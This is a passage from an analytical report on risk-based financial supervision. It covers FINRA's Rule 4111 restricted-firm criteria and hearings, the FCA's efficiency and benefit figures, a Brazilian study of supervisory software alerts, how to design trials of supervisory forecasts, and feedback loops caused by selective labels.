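| FCA requirement | Actual or likely failure to meet conditions, or a need to advance an FCA objective | Written reasons; immediate effect only if the FCA reasonably thinks it necessary | Written representations, then the Upper Tribunal, an independent court |
| PRA stages | Supervisors' judgement of how close the firm is to failure | No statutory notice for a change of stage; written reasons for an imposed requirement | None for the stage; representations and the Upper Tribunal for a requirement |
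| Prompt corrective action | Capital ratios in the bank's own reports | Basic restrictions follow from the ratio; usually advance notice of further orders | Usually a written response to further orders |

Firms seldom use the British appeal rights. Only three made representations about the FCA's first notices in 2025/26, and none went to the tribunal.

Capital ratios are easy to check, but they often fall late, after loans have gone bad and the bank has recognised the losses. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until shortly before it collapsed in March 2023. American regulators can therefore treat a bank in an unsafe condition as if it were one capital category lower, but they must first give it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Downgrading a bank on a supervisor's judgement thus requires more procedure than downgrading it on its ratios. A risk score looks like a ratio,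 but for this purpose it is closer to a judgement, because a bank can't recalculate it from its own books without the model.

### Counting events at American brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an industry body that supervises American brokerage firms under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversight. It had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. Since January 2022, FINRA's Rule 4111 has allowed it to restrict firms whose records suggest they are likely to harm customers.

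The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2021) explains why FINRA wanted this power. FINRA's examiners can find a problem, but they cannot make a firm change its business without an enforcement action, which FINRA can bring only after someone has broken a rule. Appeals then delay the penalty. By the time they end, the firm may have closed and moved its business elsewhere without paying customers the compensation it owes them.

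The rule uses no machine learning. FINRA staff count events on the public and regulatory records of each firm and its registered staff, most of whom are brokers. FINRA's *4111. Restricted Firm Obligations* sets out six categories:

- decided matters against the firm's brokers in the past five years, such as a regulatory sanction or a customer settlement of at least $15,000;
- pending matters against its brokers, including investigations;
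- brokers' departures from earlier firms after allegations, and internal reviews there;
- decided matters against the firm itself;
- pending matters against the firm itself;
- brokers who spent at least a year at a firm that has been expelled from the industry, and left it within the past five years.

Staff divide each count by the number of people registered with the firm at any time in the previous year. They compare the results with thresholds for seven firm sizes, which FINRA chose to catch the most extreme 1% to 5% of firms of each size. In an example from FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34*, a firm with four brokers has two decided matters against brokers, which meets the threshold of 0.50. The threshold for firms with 500 or more brokers is 0.10.

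A firm meets the criteria if it reaches at least two thresholds and has at least two events in the first five categories. One of the thresholds must be for decided matters or for brokers from expelled firms, so pending accusations alone can't meet the criteria. FINRA takes the counts as of 1 June each year and calculates the results at least 30 days later.

### From the count to a restriction

FINRA reviews a firm that meets the criteria before deciding whether to restrict it, according to its *Rule 4111 Frequently Asked Questions*. An analyst checks each event and can exclude duplicates and matters unrelated to sales practices. FINRA must also consider whether the firm has since dealt with the problem. A firm that meets the criteria for the first time may then dismiss enough people within 30 business days to fall below the thresholds, but it can't rehire them for a year. This may protect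 the firm's customers, but FINRA has seen groups of brokers move from one troubling firm to another, so some of the risk may move with them.

If the firm still meets the criteria, FINRA calculates a maximum deposit and invites the firm to a consultation. FINRA presumes that the firm should be restricted and should deposit the maximum. To avoid the restriction, the firm must clearly demonstrate that FINRA counted events it should have left out. To reduce the deposit, it must show that the full amount would cause serious financial hardship and a smaller one would protect investors, or that other conditions would address the concerns. Those conditions can include limits on new accounts or products, or an independent audit. The firm puts the deposit in a separate account and can't withdraw it without FINRA's consent.

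FINRA must give its decision and the facts behind it in writing within 30 days of the consultation. The firm then has seven days to request a hearing. Until the hearing officer decides, a newly restricted firm has to deposit only 25% of the required amount, or 25% of its average excess net capital (capital above the legal minimum) if that is less. Any other restrictions apply immediately. The hearing officer can approve or withdraw the requirements or send the case back, but can't choose a smaller deposit. The firm can't use the hearing to argue that an old sanction was wrong. After a final decision, it can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

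### Two firms that asked for a hearing

Reid & Rudiger was a New York brokerage with about 300 customers. FINRA counted ten registered people there. Three decided customer claims gave a ratio of 0.30, against a threshold of 0.20, and four pending investigations gave 0.40, against 0.10. FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026) describes how staff set the deposit. In symbols, their method amounts to

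deposit = *m* × [*L* + (*q* − 3)/6 × (*U* − *L*)]

*L* is 5% of the firm's average quarterly spending on pay, and *U* is 10% of its average quarterly revenue. For the score *q*, an analyst gives 1 to 3 points, with 3 the worst, on each of three questions: whether the firm's staff has improved in the past year, how good its supervision is, and how the firm did in recent examinations. The multiplier *m* is 1, 1.5 or 2, depending on the size of pending customer claims relative to the firm's excess capital and revenue.

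For Reid & Rudiger, *L* was $23,348, *U* was $75,667 and *q* was 8, which gives $66,947. The multiplier was 2 because of $6.1 million in pending claims. Doubling $66,947 gives $133,894, which appears in the decision as $133,984. A committee rounded the amount down to $133,000.

The firm objected that it had settled two of the customer claims, for $15,000 and $21,000, only to avoid legal costs. It also pointed out that all four pending events came from a single FINRA investigation, and argued that FINRA could push any firm it disliked over the threshold by sending enough notices of intended charges. The hearing officer rejected these arguments because, under the rule, every settlement of $15,000 or more counts, and each person's pending matters count separately. Counting the four events as one would not have changed the result, since one event among ten people gives 0.10, which still meets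 the threshold.

The worry about a conflict of interest is still reasonable. The rule is meant to limit the problem by requiring more than pending matters, but a firm can meet that requirement by employing brokers from expelled firms, and FINRA also does the expelling.

Two weeks later, another hearing officer reached a different result in FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026). Spartan had 110 registered people. It had twelve pending events, or 0.109 per registered person, above the threshold of 0.05. It also had eleven people from expelled firms, or 0.10 per registered person, above the threshold of 0.03. FINRA first proposed a deposit of $1,135,000 and raised it to $1,851,000 six weeks later. Spartan said FINRA did not explain the increase. The higher figure is 20% of Spartan's average quarterly revenue, the most the formula can produce.

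The hearing officer sent Spartan's case back. FINRA's computer system had at times given staff inaccurate information that they had not fully checked and corrected. Staff had also not disclosed how they reached their conclusions, which left Spartan with "little opportunity to rebut presumptions". According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2020), FINRA considered a transparent formula for the deposit when it proposed the rule, but decided that firms were too varied for a uniform one. Its staff later built a uniform formula. The officer in the Reid & Rudiger case found that formula reasonable, while the officer in Spartan's case objected that the firm had to respond to calculations it had not seen.

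Spartan also complained that seven of the twelve people with pending matters had left. Without them the ratio would have been 5/110, or 0.045, and the firm would have reached only one threshold. Counting recent leavers stops a firm from dismissing people in May to avoid meeting the criteria in June. But a firm that gets rid of its riskiest brokers, as FINRA would want, can still meet the criteria because of them. The outcome then depends largely on whether the analyst gives the firm credit for having changed.

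The Reid & Rudiger case raises the separate problem of timing. FINRA's investigation began in 2020 and led to notices of intended charges in August 2024. The count under Rule 4111 came in June 2025, the restriction in February 2026 and the hearing officer's approval on 29 June 2026. By then the firm had been closed for two months and FINRA had expelled it under a settlement, as InvestmentNews' *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (2026) reported. FX News Group's *FINRA expels Reid & Rudiger, bars cofounders* reports that customers lost about $2.7 million from excessive trading in 20 accounts over six years. The rule identified a harmful firm, but only after FINRA had found much of the harm by other means. The full deposit equalled about 5% of the losses, and the firm owed at most $33,250 of it during the hearing.

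### Whether old records predict new misconduct

There is good evidence that broker misconduct is partly predictable. Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin, economists at FINRA, found in 2015 that brokers' past disclosures helped predict later harm to investors. The fifth of brokers with the highest predicted risk accounted for more than half of the harmful cases in their sample. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that prior offenders were about five times as likely to commit new misconduct as the average adviser. Misconduct from as long as nine years earlier was still linked to new misconduct.

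Those results are about individuals, but the rule restricts firms, so FINRA applied its criteria to past data, according to the SEC notice. Between 45 and 80 firms would have met the criteria each year from 2013 to 2019, or 1.3% to 2.0% of the total. The 77 firms that met them in 2013 had 1,552 new events by the end of 2019, 6.1 times as many per registered person as other firms of the same size. For the groups of firms that met the criteria in each year from 2013 to 2017, the multiple ranged from about 6 to 20.

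These differences are large, but they don't measure the rule's precision. A ratio of averages can be high because a few firms have hundreds of events, even if many others have hardly any. Firms' records were uneven when they met the criteria, with an average of 25 to 52 past events, depending on the year, but a median of about 9 to 18. Some of the later events were regulatory actions, so if FINRA watched firms with bad records more closely, selective labels may explain part of the difference.

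FINRA acknowledges that the rule may also miss dangerous firms that are new, avoid marks on their records, under-report events or stay just below the thresholds. It considered a Canadian approach in which the regulator chooses firms case by case and can use confidential information. This would have been harder to evade and might have caught more of the dangerous firms. FINRA preferred published thresholds partly because firms close to them would have a reason to improve.

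It is unknown whether firms have improved, and apparently nobody has published an evaluation of the rule's effects. Counting the firms that meet the criteria would not show whether the rule worked, because the number had already fallen from 80 in 2013 to 45 in 2019, before the rule existed. PIABA, the bar association for investors' lawyers, complained in its *Comment Letter* that the proposal sought to "incentivize" good behaviour instead of enforcing it.

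For some time it was unclear whether FINRA was using the rule. FINRA was supposed to mark restricted firms on BrokerCheck, its public register, from June 2023. Rozen reported in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* that a consultancy had searched the records of nearly 3,400 active firms and 12,500 inactive ones and found none marked. FINRA declined to say whether it had restricted any. The 2026 hearings show that it has since tried to restrict at least two.

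### Whether it is fair to restrict a firm for its risk

According to Spartan, four of its eleven people from expelled firms had clean records. They still counted against the firm because brokers with that background are riskier on average. The main fairness objection to acting on forecasts is that a firm bears a burden for what similar people or firms have done. This objection applies even more to a machine-learning score, which may combine dozens of such resemblances.

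Defenders of acting on forecasts can reply that financial regulation has always acted on risk. Applicants for a licence must show that they are fit to run a firm, even if they have never harmed anyone. Banks must hold capital against loans that most borrowers will repay, and prompt corrective action restricts a thinly capitalised bank even if its managers did nothing wrong. If regulators had to wait for proof of misconduct, they could often act only after people had been harmed.

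The reply works well for capital but less well for brokers' backgrounds. Having too little capital makes a bank more dangerous, and the bank can fix that by raising more. A broker's past job with a bad employer doesn't itself harm anyone, and the broker's current firm can address it only by parting with the broker. Removing the four people with clean records would not have brought Spartan below the threshold, since the other seven still gave 0.064, twice the limit. At a firm closer to the threshold, one such person could determine whether the firm crosses it.

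How much a false positive matters depends on the burden it puts on the firm. Even at a precision of 12%, a phone call is hardly unfair to the 88% of flagged firms that were flagged wrongly. A deposit under Rule 4111 can be a heavy burden because the firm must deduct it from its net capital, even though the money still belongs to the firm and the formula limits the deposit to 20% of a quarter's revenue, or about 5% of a year's. Reid & Rudiger had $333,674 of excess capital to cover a deposit of $133,000. Spartan said that its excess had averaged about $490,000, roughly a quarter of the deposit FINRA wanted. The full deposit would have left Spartan without enough capital to operate unless its owners put in more money.

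A deposit requirement that could close a firm should rarely be imposed by mistake, and FINRA's figures don't show that mistakes are rare. The analyst's review and the consultation should catch some of them, but the rule makes the firm prove its case at the consultation. It would be fairer to put that burden on the firm only for small deposits, and to require FINRA to produce its own current evidence about the firm before demanding more than the firm's excess capital. FINRA could use recent examination results, which already enter the formula through *q*.

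Firms also need to be able to check the calculation. Spartan's lawyers could divide 12 by 110, see which 12 people were counted and argue about each of them. With a random forest of 500 trees, a firm would depend on the regulator to disclose the inputs, correct any that were wrong and run the model again.

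## Measuring saved time and prevented harm

When Marlow Street Finance stopped lending, its supervisor could have claimed three successes: software had saved analysts some work on the firm's return, the model had drawn his attention to the firm in April when he might otherwise have noticed it in September, and some borrowers had avoided loans they could not repay. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Software can save hours on unimportant work, and a supervisor who learns of a problem five months early may still do nothing until September.

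To show that a tool saves time, an authority has to compare the hours staff spend on similar cases with and without it, including the hours they spend correcting its mistakes. It should assign cases to the tool at random, because staff may otherwise give it the easy ones.

To show that a forecast helps it detect problems earlier, a regulator needs the date it detected each problem and a good estimate of when it would have done so without the forecast. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has said that data-driven regulation helps the FCA "identify risks sooner". In October 2026 the FCA announced plans to automate more supervision and intervene more quickly, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. The share of cases that the FCA finds itself rose from 28% to nearly 40%, but this is weak evidence of earlier detection because the share also rises when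 outside reports fall. If the FCA had found 28 cases in both years while outside reports fell from 72 to 42, its share would have risen from 28% to 40%.

The claim that supervision prevented harm is the hardest to support, because it requires comparing firms the authority acted on with similar firms it left alone.

### Four hours to six minutes

In its annual report for 2025/26, the FCA says that automating less complex supervisory cases cut processing time "from up to 4 hours to an average of 6 minutes". In the press release for the report, it credits "AI automation".

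The FCA compares the longest of the old cases with the average new one, which takes six minutes. The average saving is 174 minutes per case if the old average was three hours, but 24 minutes if it was half an hour. The FCA gives neither the old average nor the number of cases alongside the claim, so readers can't work out the total hours saved. It is also unclear whether the six minutes are staff time or the time from opening a case to closing it.

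The saving may well be large, but its value depends on the error rate, which the FCA does not give there either. Suppose each case used to take two hours on average. Automating 1,000 cases then saves 1,900 hours, worth £114,000 at £60 an hour. If the software wrongly closes ten more cases than people would have, and customers lose £50,000 in each, the total loss is £500,000.

Even a perfect version of this figure would not measure the effect of risk forecasts, because the software, like triage, works on cases that have already reached the FCA. Forecasting could benefit indirectly if staff used the spare hours to visit firms with high risk scores, but to measure that benefit the FCA would have to record how staff used the time.

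Reducing the time firms spend on reporting can also delay forecasts. The FCA ended eight regulatory returns and made five others annual instead of quarterly, as part of changes that it says save firms £16 million a year. A model that relied on one of those five returns would now receive some figures nine months later.

The FCA tracks its wider efficiency through service standards and a survey of firms. According to *A smarter regulator*, the FCA met its upper targets on 46 of 50 standards in 2025/26. Firms with dedicated supervisors rated the FCA's effectiveness at 7.0 out of 10, up from 6.8, though only 45 answered. The rating from other firms, excluding consumer lenders, rose from 7.2 to 7.6. The FCA acknowledges that these ratings measure sentiment, not effects on consumers. Firms might also give higher ratings to a regulator that made fewer demands on them.

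### How the FCA reaches £5.6 billion

The FCA estimates that its rules produced £5,613 million of benefits in 2025/26, or £7.2 for every £1 it spent on running itself. The ratio is the benefits divided by the year's funding requirement of £784 million.

The larger number comes from the cost-benefit analyses that the FCA publishes when it makes rules. As the FCA's *Our positive impact* explains, its economists take the benefits they expected from each rule over ten years and discount them by 3.5% a year. They then convert the total into an equal annual amount. In symbols, with *B*ₜ the expected benefit in year *t*:

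annual benefit = Σ (*B*ₜ / 1.035ᵗ) / Σ (1 / 1.035ᵗ)

Both sums run over ten years. A rule that brings nothing for five years and then £200 million a year for the next five would therefore count as about £91 million in each of the ten years, including the first five. The economists adjust these amounts for inflation and add them up for all the rules that took effect in the past decade.

The £5.6 billion figure is a sum of earlier forecasts, some almost ten years old, so it would be the same whatever firms and consumers did in 2025/26. It leaves out firms' compliance costs, which can be large and which customers may end up paying. It also leaves out benefits that the economists couldn't put a monetary value on, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

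The FCA says on its methodology page that it doesn't count gains from stronger supervision or better use of data. The FCA's *RI-M02*, a web page on the same figure, labels it "aggregate benefits from our policy work". But the annual report presents it as the combined effect of policy, supervision and enforcement, and the press release attributes it to "decisive action". Supervision makes some firms follow rules they would otherwise ignore, but the cost-benefit analyses assume that firms comply, so the estimate doesn't depend on how many offenders supervisors catch.

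A successful forecasting model could lower the £7.2 ratio. If the FCA spent an extra £10 million on a model that prevented £100 million of harm, the ratio would fall from 7.16 to 7.07, because the FCA would count the cost but not the benefit.

For the same reason, the decline in the ratio from 10.2 in 2022/23 is not evidence that supervision got worse. Most of the decline came from a fall in estimated benefits, from £7.3 billion to £5.6 billion in today's prices. That can happen when a valuable rule becomes more than ten years old and drops out of the sum. Changes of method also affect the estimates. The FCA's *Positive impact 2024* (2024) put annual benefits at £8.7 billion, but under the current method no year since 2021/22 exceeds £7.3 billion.

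Some other results in the annual report are closer to supervision. The FCA says its insurance work contributed to £200 million of compensation, about £740 each, for 270,000 people whose insurers underpaid them when their cars were written off. But the money compensated for harm that had already happened, and the FCA credits supervisory action and firms' own corrections and doesn't mention a forecast.

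### How Brazil's alerts reach a bank

The most direct evidence on what supervisors achieve when software prompts them comes from the Central Bank of Brazil. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) uses the central bank's confidential records. Van Doornik works at the central bank.

Inspectors there visit each institution every one to three years. Since the end of 2010, software has also monitored institutions continuously between visits, using three kinds of check:

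- It compares an institution with its own past. An alert might follow a steep fall in capital, even if capital is still above the legal minimum.
- It compares the institution with its peers, and might pick out one whose profits are falling while similar lenders in the region are doing well.
- It looks for contradictions in the reports, such as branch deposits that do not add up to the total the parent bank reported.

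These examples are hypothetical, because the central bank keeps the exact procedures secret.

An alert goes first to analysts in a monitoring unit, who write up the concern and any research they have done. They then notify the department responsible for banks, for credit cooperatives and other lenders, or for conduct. Supervisors there gather more information and decide how to respond, with options ranging from an email to a visit. Degryse and colleagues call the resulting action a "SupTech event". It carries no fine, requires no new capital and stays private. The typical institution resolves the matter in 25 days, although a few slow cases raise the average to about 50.

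The tool selects institutions and only rarely individual loans. Very few of the events concerned an institution's loans, and supervisors did not tell banks which borrowers to drop. The effects on lending are more interesting because banks chose those changes themselves.

### What changed after a supervisor got in touch

The study covers 1,285 institutions that lend to companies, including some that are not banks. Between 2010 and 2022, 204 of them had at least one event. They tended to be larger than the others, with thinner capital and lower profits, so a direct comparison would be misleading. Degryse and colleagues therefore compared changes, a method called difference-in-differences:

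effect = change at contacted banks − change at comparison banks

The researchers compared banks that supervisors had contacted with banks they never contacted or had not contacted yet. If problem loans rose from 4.0% to 5.1% of assets at contacted banks and from 4.0% to 4.3% at the others, the estimated effect would be 0.8 percentage points, the difference between the two increases. The researchers followed each contacted bank for two years after its first event and adjusted for differences such as size and capital.

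| Who | Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted banks | Problem loans | Up about 20% |
| Contacted banks | Money set aside for loan losses | Up about 20% |
| Contacted banks | Capital, profitability, total lending | No clear change |
| Their borrowers in arrears | Credit from the contacted bank | Down 3% to 5% |
| Their borrowers in arrears | Interest rate | Up 9% to 10% |
| Their borrowers in arrears | Length of loans | Down 15% to 17% |
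| Their borrowers in arrears | Jobs and revenue | Down about 1% |
| Other banks in the same municipality | Problem loans | Up 12% |
| Other banks in the same municipality | Money set aside for loan losses | Up 10% |

Problem loans rose by 0.8 percentage points of total assets, with a margin of error from roughly 0.2 to 1.4 points. The increase appeared almost at once and faded after 15 to 18 months.

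The researchers' explanation for the increase in problem loans is that the loans were already bad and the banks had been slow to admit it. But if the software picked out banks whose loans were about to go bad, problem loans would rise after the alert even if supervisors achieved nothing. The researchers found no unusual trend before the events, which is reassuring but can't rule this out, since an early warning is supposed to come before the trend.

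Their best evidence comes from borrowers who had loans from several banks. After an event, the contacted bank lowered its credit ratings for its riskiest borrowers, bringing those ratings closer to the ones other banks gave the same companies. That fits a bank correcting its optimism better than a sudden decline in the quality of its loans.

The researchers also matched each contacted bank with a similar one that supervisors never contacted. Separately, they compared contacted banks only with banks that supervisors contacted more than two years later. Both comparisons gave similar results for problem loans, although the matched one also showed a small fall in profitability. The effects disappeared when the researchers assigned invented dates to the events.

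### Lending to weaker firms

The evidence on lending is stronger because it comes from comparing banks that lend to the same firm. Suppose a bakery borrows from two banks, only one of which has heard from its supervisor. If the bakery's sales collapse, both banks see the same collapse. If their lending to the bakery then diverges, the difference is more likely to come from the banks than from the bakery.

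Contacted banks lent less to firms that had been behind on payments to them in the previous quarter, although their lending did not fall on average. Credit to these firms grew between 2.1 and 4.4 percentage points a quarter more slowly, depending on the controls, and 2.6 points more slowly with the strictest ones. The headline figure of 5% is therefore at the upper end. Firms in arrears also paid higher interest, about 33% on a loan that would otherwise have carried 30%. Collateral requirements did not change.

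Comparing two lenders to the same firm is possible only for firms with at least two lenders, which make up about half the observations. A firm with a single bank might lose more credit than these firms, or it might keep its credit because the bank knows it well.

Weaker firms could not fully replace the lost credit elsewhere. A one-standard-deviation increase in such a firm's dependence on contacted banks reduced its jobs and revenue by 1%, though the revenue estimate is only weakly significant. The average borrower saw no clear change. These effects are small compared with those of on-site inspections, which cut credit to unproductive firms by 20% in one earlier study and 60% in another.

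It is hard to tell whether the cut in lending was good for Brazil. A bank that keeps lending to a hopeless business to avoid admitting a loss wastes money that a better business could use. But some firms that miss a payment recover, and the cut may have led those firms to shed jobs unnecessarily. The study offers only indirect evidence of prevented harm, because it measures how much risk banks took and reported, not how many bank failures supervisors prevented or how much money depositors would have lost.

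### Why a private message might change a bank

Degryse and colleagues attribute the effects to moral suasion, the pressure a regulator can exert by stating its views without imposing a penalty. A bank that receives a query learns what worries its supervisor and how much the supervisor can see. It may then take more care in areas the query didn't cover, such as its lending.

Some features of the events lend support to this explanation. Supervisors did not order banks to raise capital, and the public did not hear about the events, so neither capital rules nor nervous investors are an obvious cause. The effect was also no stronger at banks with little capital or at banks under more scrutiny from investors.

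The researchers offer three further comparisons. Problem loans rose by 1.0 percentage point of assets after events about breaches of regulation and by 0.2 points after events about inconsistent reports. They rose by 0.8 points when an experienced team handled the event and did not rise when the team was inexperienced. They rose by 0.8 points at banks in cities without a central bank office and by 0.4 points at banks in cities with one. All three gaps fit the explanation, but the margins of error are wide. On a rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent, chance could explain each gap, and the evidence is especially weak for the one between cities with and without an office.

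The effect on neighbouring banks could be the most valuable finding, because it would mean one email improves reporting at several institutions. Researchers have found similar deterrence in tax enforcement. But the main regression for neighbours adjusts for each bank's own features and for nationwide monthly changes, but not for local conditions in each municipality. If a drought ruined local farms, loans would go bad at every bank in town, and one of those banks might also trigger an alert. The rise at neighbouring banks could then have nothing to do with supervision.

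### A discussant's doubts

Oana Peia, an economist at University College Dublin, responded to an earlier draft at a workshop in October 2024. In her slides, also titled *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, she praised the data and execution but raised several doubts.

She was surprised that so few institutions had a second event, but the main reason is probably that events were rare overall. In the final data, 174 institutions had one event, 25 had two and 5 had three or more, which makes at least 239 events. If those had fallen on the 1,285 institutions by chance, about 20 institutions would have had more than one, compared with the actual 30. She suggested that either the first event had a lasting effect or banks had learned how to avoid alerts. A lasting effect seems less likely now that the estimated effect fades within 18 months. Learning to avoid alerts would be an example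 of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once people act on it.

Peia also asked how the events overlapped with scheduled inspections. Since inspectors come every one to three years, many banks would have had an inspection within two years of an event, and the inspection could explain some of the apparent effect. Banks in the comparison group had inspections too, so the overlap would distort the results only if events and inspections tended to coincide. She suggested checking whether contacted banks later did better in inspections and stress tests or received fewer penalties. Any of these would measure success better than the bank's own report of its problem loans.

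Another concern was that the comparison group included neighbouring banks, which also seemed to react. This would make the effect look smaller than it was. The 2025 version leaves these banks out, and the main results hold. Peia also questioned whether events at banks and at other lenders were comparable, and whether depositors might hear about supervisors' visits. If the news reached neighbouring banks, it could have reached depositors too.

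Her most useful suggestion was to compare institutions that supervisors contacted with those that triggered an alert but were not contacted. The software would have flagged both groups, so the difference in their outcomes would be closer to the effect of the supervisor's action. The comparison would still be imperfect, because analysts presumably dismissed the alerts that worried them least.

### Forecast or inconsistency check

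Comparing a bank with its past and its peers is meant to predict trouble, since falling capital often comes before worse problems. Adding up branch deposits checks for errors in a report the bank has already filed. The software makes at most a loose kind of forecast. The researchers say it works essentially as an early warning system, but they describe no outcome it is trained to predict and no period within which trouble should follow.

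The recorded concerns support the same conclusion. The researchers classify 60% of them as breaches of regulation and the rest as inconsistencies in financial reports. Neither category is about future distress, although the two categories combine twenty more specific types of concern, some of which may be. The grouping is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a tool that acts before a bank has broken any rule.

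Human judgement also comes between the alert and the action. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2024), a set of slides for the same workshop, describes the events as "automatic alerts" but calls human intervention "indispensable". The 2025 paper defines an event more clearly as the supervisor's action. It doesn't report how many alerts analysts dismissed or how many troubled banks the software missed, so readers can't calculate the software's precision or recall.

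The study is therefore good evidence that a light, private contact from a supervisor can change what a bank reports and whom it lends to, but much weaker evidence for the value of the software that chose the banks. If banks became more careful because they realised someone was watching, emails to randomly chosen banks might have worked almost as well.

### When prevention makes a forecast look wrong

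Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 lenders a 30% chance of failing without intervention. Supervisors visit all of them and prevent half the failures, so 15 lenders fail instead of 30. An analyst who compares the forecasts with the outcomes would wrongly conclude that the model overstates risk by a factor of two. If the visits had prevented no failures, the same comparison would have shown the model to be accurate.

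In general, if *p* is the risk without a visit and *a* is the share of failures that visits prevent, the failure rate among visited firms is

observed rate = *p*(1 − *a*)

An observed failure rate of 15% among visited firms could mean that their risk without visits was 30% and the visits prevented half the failures, or that their risk was 15% and the visits prevented none. More data on visited firms will not settle the question. Anyone defending the system can therefore cite a flagged firm's failure as evidence that the forecast was right, or its survival as evidence that supervision worked.

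The error can also make the software look better than it is. In Brazil, contact from a supervisor led banks to report more problem loans. An analyst who judged the alerts by later problem loans would count that increase as evidence that the alerts were accurate, even if supervisors had caused it.

Supervisors can test both the forecast and the visits by leaving some flagged firms unvisited at random. If 200 lenders have the same score and supervisors visit half of them by lottery, the failure rate in the unvisited half shows how risky such firms are, and the difference between the halves shows the effect of the visits. If 30 of the unvisited lenders fail and only 15 of the visited ones do, the forecast has correctly identified risky firms and the visits have halved their failure rate.

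### A trial that a supervisor could run

A lottery makes most sense near the threshold, where managers are least sure whether a visit is worthwhile. Supervisors can then keep visiting their most worrying firms, which few would agree to ignore for the sake of research. The hypothetical conduct regulator with 200 visits a year could visit the 100 firms with the highest scores as usual, then choose 100 of the next 200 by lottery.

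The trial requires no extra visits. If evidence of serious harm emerges at a firm that lost the draw, supervisors should still act, but analysts should keep the firm in its original group so that the comparison stays fair. The result would apply to firms near the threshold and might not hold for those at the top of the list.

Serious harm is too rare to be the main outcome. Even among all flagged firms, detecting a one-quarter drop in serious harm would take about 1,600 firms in each group, as calculated earlier. A more common problem would give an answer sooner. Suppose a sample of loan files would reveal poor affordability checks at 30% of unvisited lenders and 20% of visited ones. The trial would then need about 290 firms in each group, or three years of visits. Someone who doesn't know which firms had a visit should check the files at every firm in both groups. If the authority relied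 instead on problems that examiners happened to record, selective labels would make the visited firms look worse.

This lottery measures the effect of a visit. To find out whether supervisors choose which firms to visit better with the model than without it, an authority could introduce the model in stages. If it had twelve supervisory teams, it could draw lots for three to start using the model immediately and add three more every six months. Each team would make the same number of visits as before, so any improvement would have to come from choosing different firms or visiting them sooner. The events in Brazil also happened at different times, but supervisors chose the banks and the dates, which is why the researchers needed so many extra checks.

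With twelve teams, only a large improvement would stand out from the ordinary differences between them. Analysts should compare teams that have the model with those still waiting for it. If they used teams that started early as a baseline for those that started later, a fading effect like the one in Brazil could distort the result.

Either design can underestimate the effect of a visit if firms learn from each other. Suppose a visit reduces a bad practice by 8 percentage points at the visited firm and by 5 points at its unvisited neighbours. A comparison within one town would find an effect of only 3 points. Where such learning seems likely, the authority should draw lots between towns or types of business instead of individual firms.

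Before the first draw, the authority should publish the main outcome, when it will be measured and the method of analysis. In the American workplace trial, the planned analysis found a 3% reduction in injuries and a later one found 9%. Both may be defensible, but an authority that wants its tool to succeed will be tempted to pick the larger number. In a trial of early warnings, measuring after 6, 12 and 24 months would also show whether any benefit lasts.

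The authority should then set the benefits against everyone's costs:

net benefit = harm averted + value of staff time saved − cost of the tool and the visits − costs to firms − losses to borrowers

At the earlier figures of £20,000 per visit for the regulator and £30,000 for the firm, 100 visits cost £5 million, excluding the cost of the model. Compensation transfers money from the firm to the customer, so an authority can reasonably count it as a benefit to consumers but should not also present it as a gain to the economy.

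Supervisory visits may help some loan applicants and harm others. If visited lenders turn away 500 people, perhaps 300 would have struggled to repay and are better off without the loan. The other 200 would have managed, and may now have to borrow at a higher rate or go without a car they need for work. A trial that records only defaults would count the benefit to the 300 but miss the harm to the 200, so the authority should survey rejected applicants as well as borrowers.

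## Keeping the model valid as firms and data change

A model that works well in a trial can still go wrong later, even if nobody changes it. Its training records may come mostly from firms that examiners chose to visit, firms may learn what lowers their scores, and changes in the economy may cause kinds of failure that aren't in the records.

### When examiners find problems only where they look

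A hypothetical regulator oversees 1,000 car lenders and 1,000 mortgage brokers, with 100 offenders in each group. Its examiners visit 200 lenders and 50 brokers at random and catch every offender among them, 20 lenders and 5 brokers.

Suppose an analyst labels every unvisited firm 0 in the training data. The data will then contain 20 offenders among 1,000 lenders and 5 among 1,000 brokers. The model will learn risks of 2% and 0.5%, although the true risk is 10% in both groups. If managers divide next year's 250 visits in proportion to those risks, they will again assign 200 to lenders and 50 to brokers. Examiners will again find about 20 and 5 offenders, so the new records will seem to confirm the model. More years of data won't correct the error, because the same error will recur each year.

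The error grows if the groups differ even slightly. Suppose 11% of lenders and 10% of brokers are offenders. Each round of retraining then multiplies the ratio of visits by 1.1, and a 4:1 split becomes more than 10:1 after ten years. A regulator that ranked the groups by risk would go wrong faster, sending all 250 visits to lenders in the second year and finding no offending brokers.

Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a similar result for software that directs police patrols. In their model, police keep returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Crime reports from residents reduce the effect but don't remove it.

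Complaints can have the same effect in finance. Suppose 10% of firms in each group are offenders, and complaints expose another 15 lenders and 5 brokers each year. The ratio of lender visits to broker visits then drifts from 4:1 to 3:1 and stays there, because complaints expose three lenders for every broker. Brokers whose customers don't realise they have been cheated still get too few visits.

The repair starts with recording which firms examiners visited and leaving the label blank for the rest. The analyst can then divide offenders by visits, which gives 20/200 and 5/50, or 10% for both groups. She can also give each offender a weight based on πᵢ, the chance that examiners would visit that firm:

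estimated offenders = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the offenders found

Lenders had a 20% chance of a visit and brokers a 5% chance, so each offending lender found counts as 5 and each offending broker as 20. With these weights, both totals come to 100. Ensign and Friedler likewise found that changing a system's inputs can stop the feedback loop without changing the system itself.

The broker estimate is imprecise, because 5 offenders in 50 visits are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Wrongly recording one broker as an offender would raise the estimated total by 20. The regulator should therefore shift some visits to brokers next year and choose a share of visits at random in every later year.

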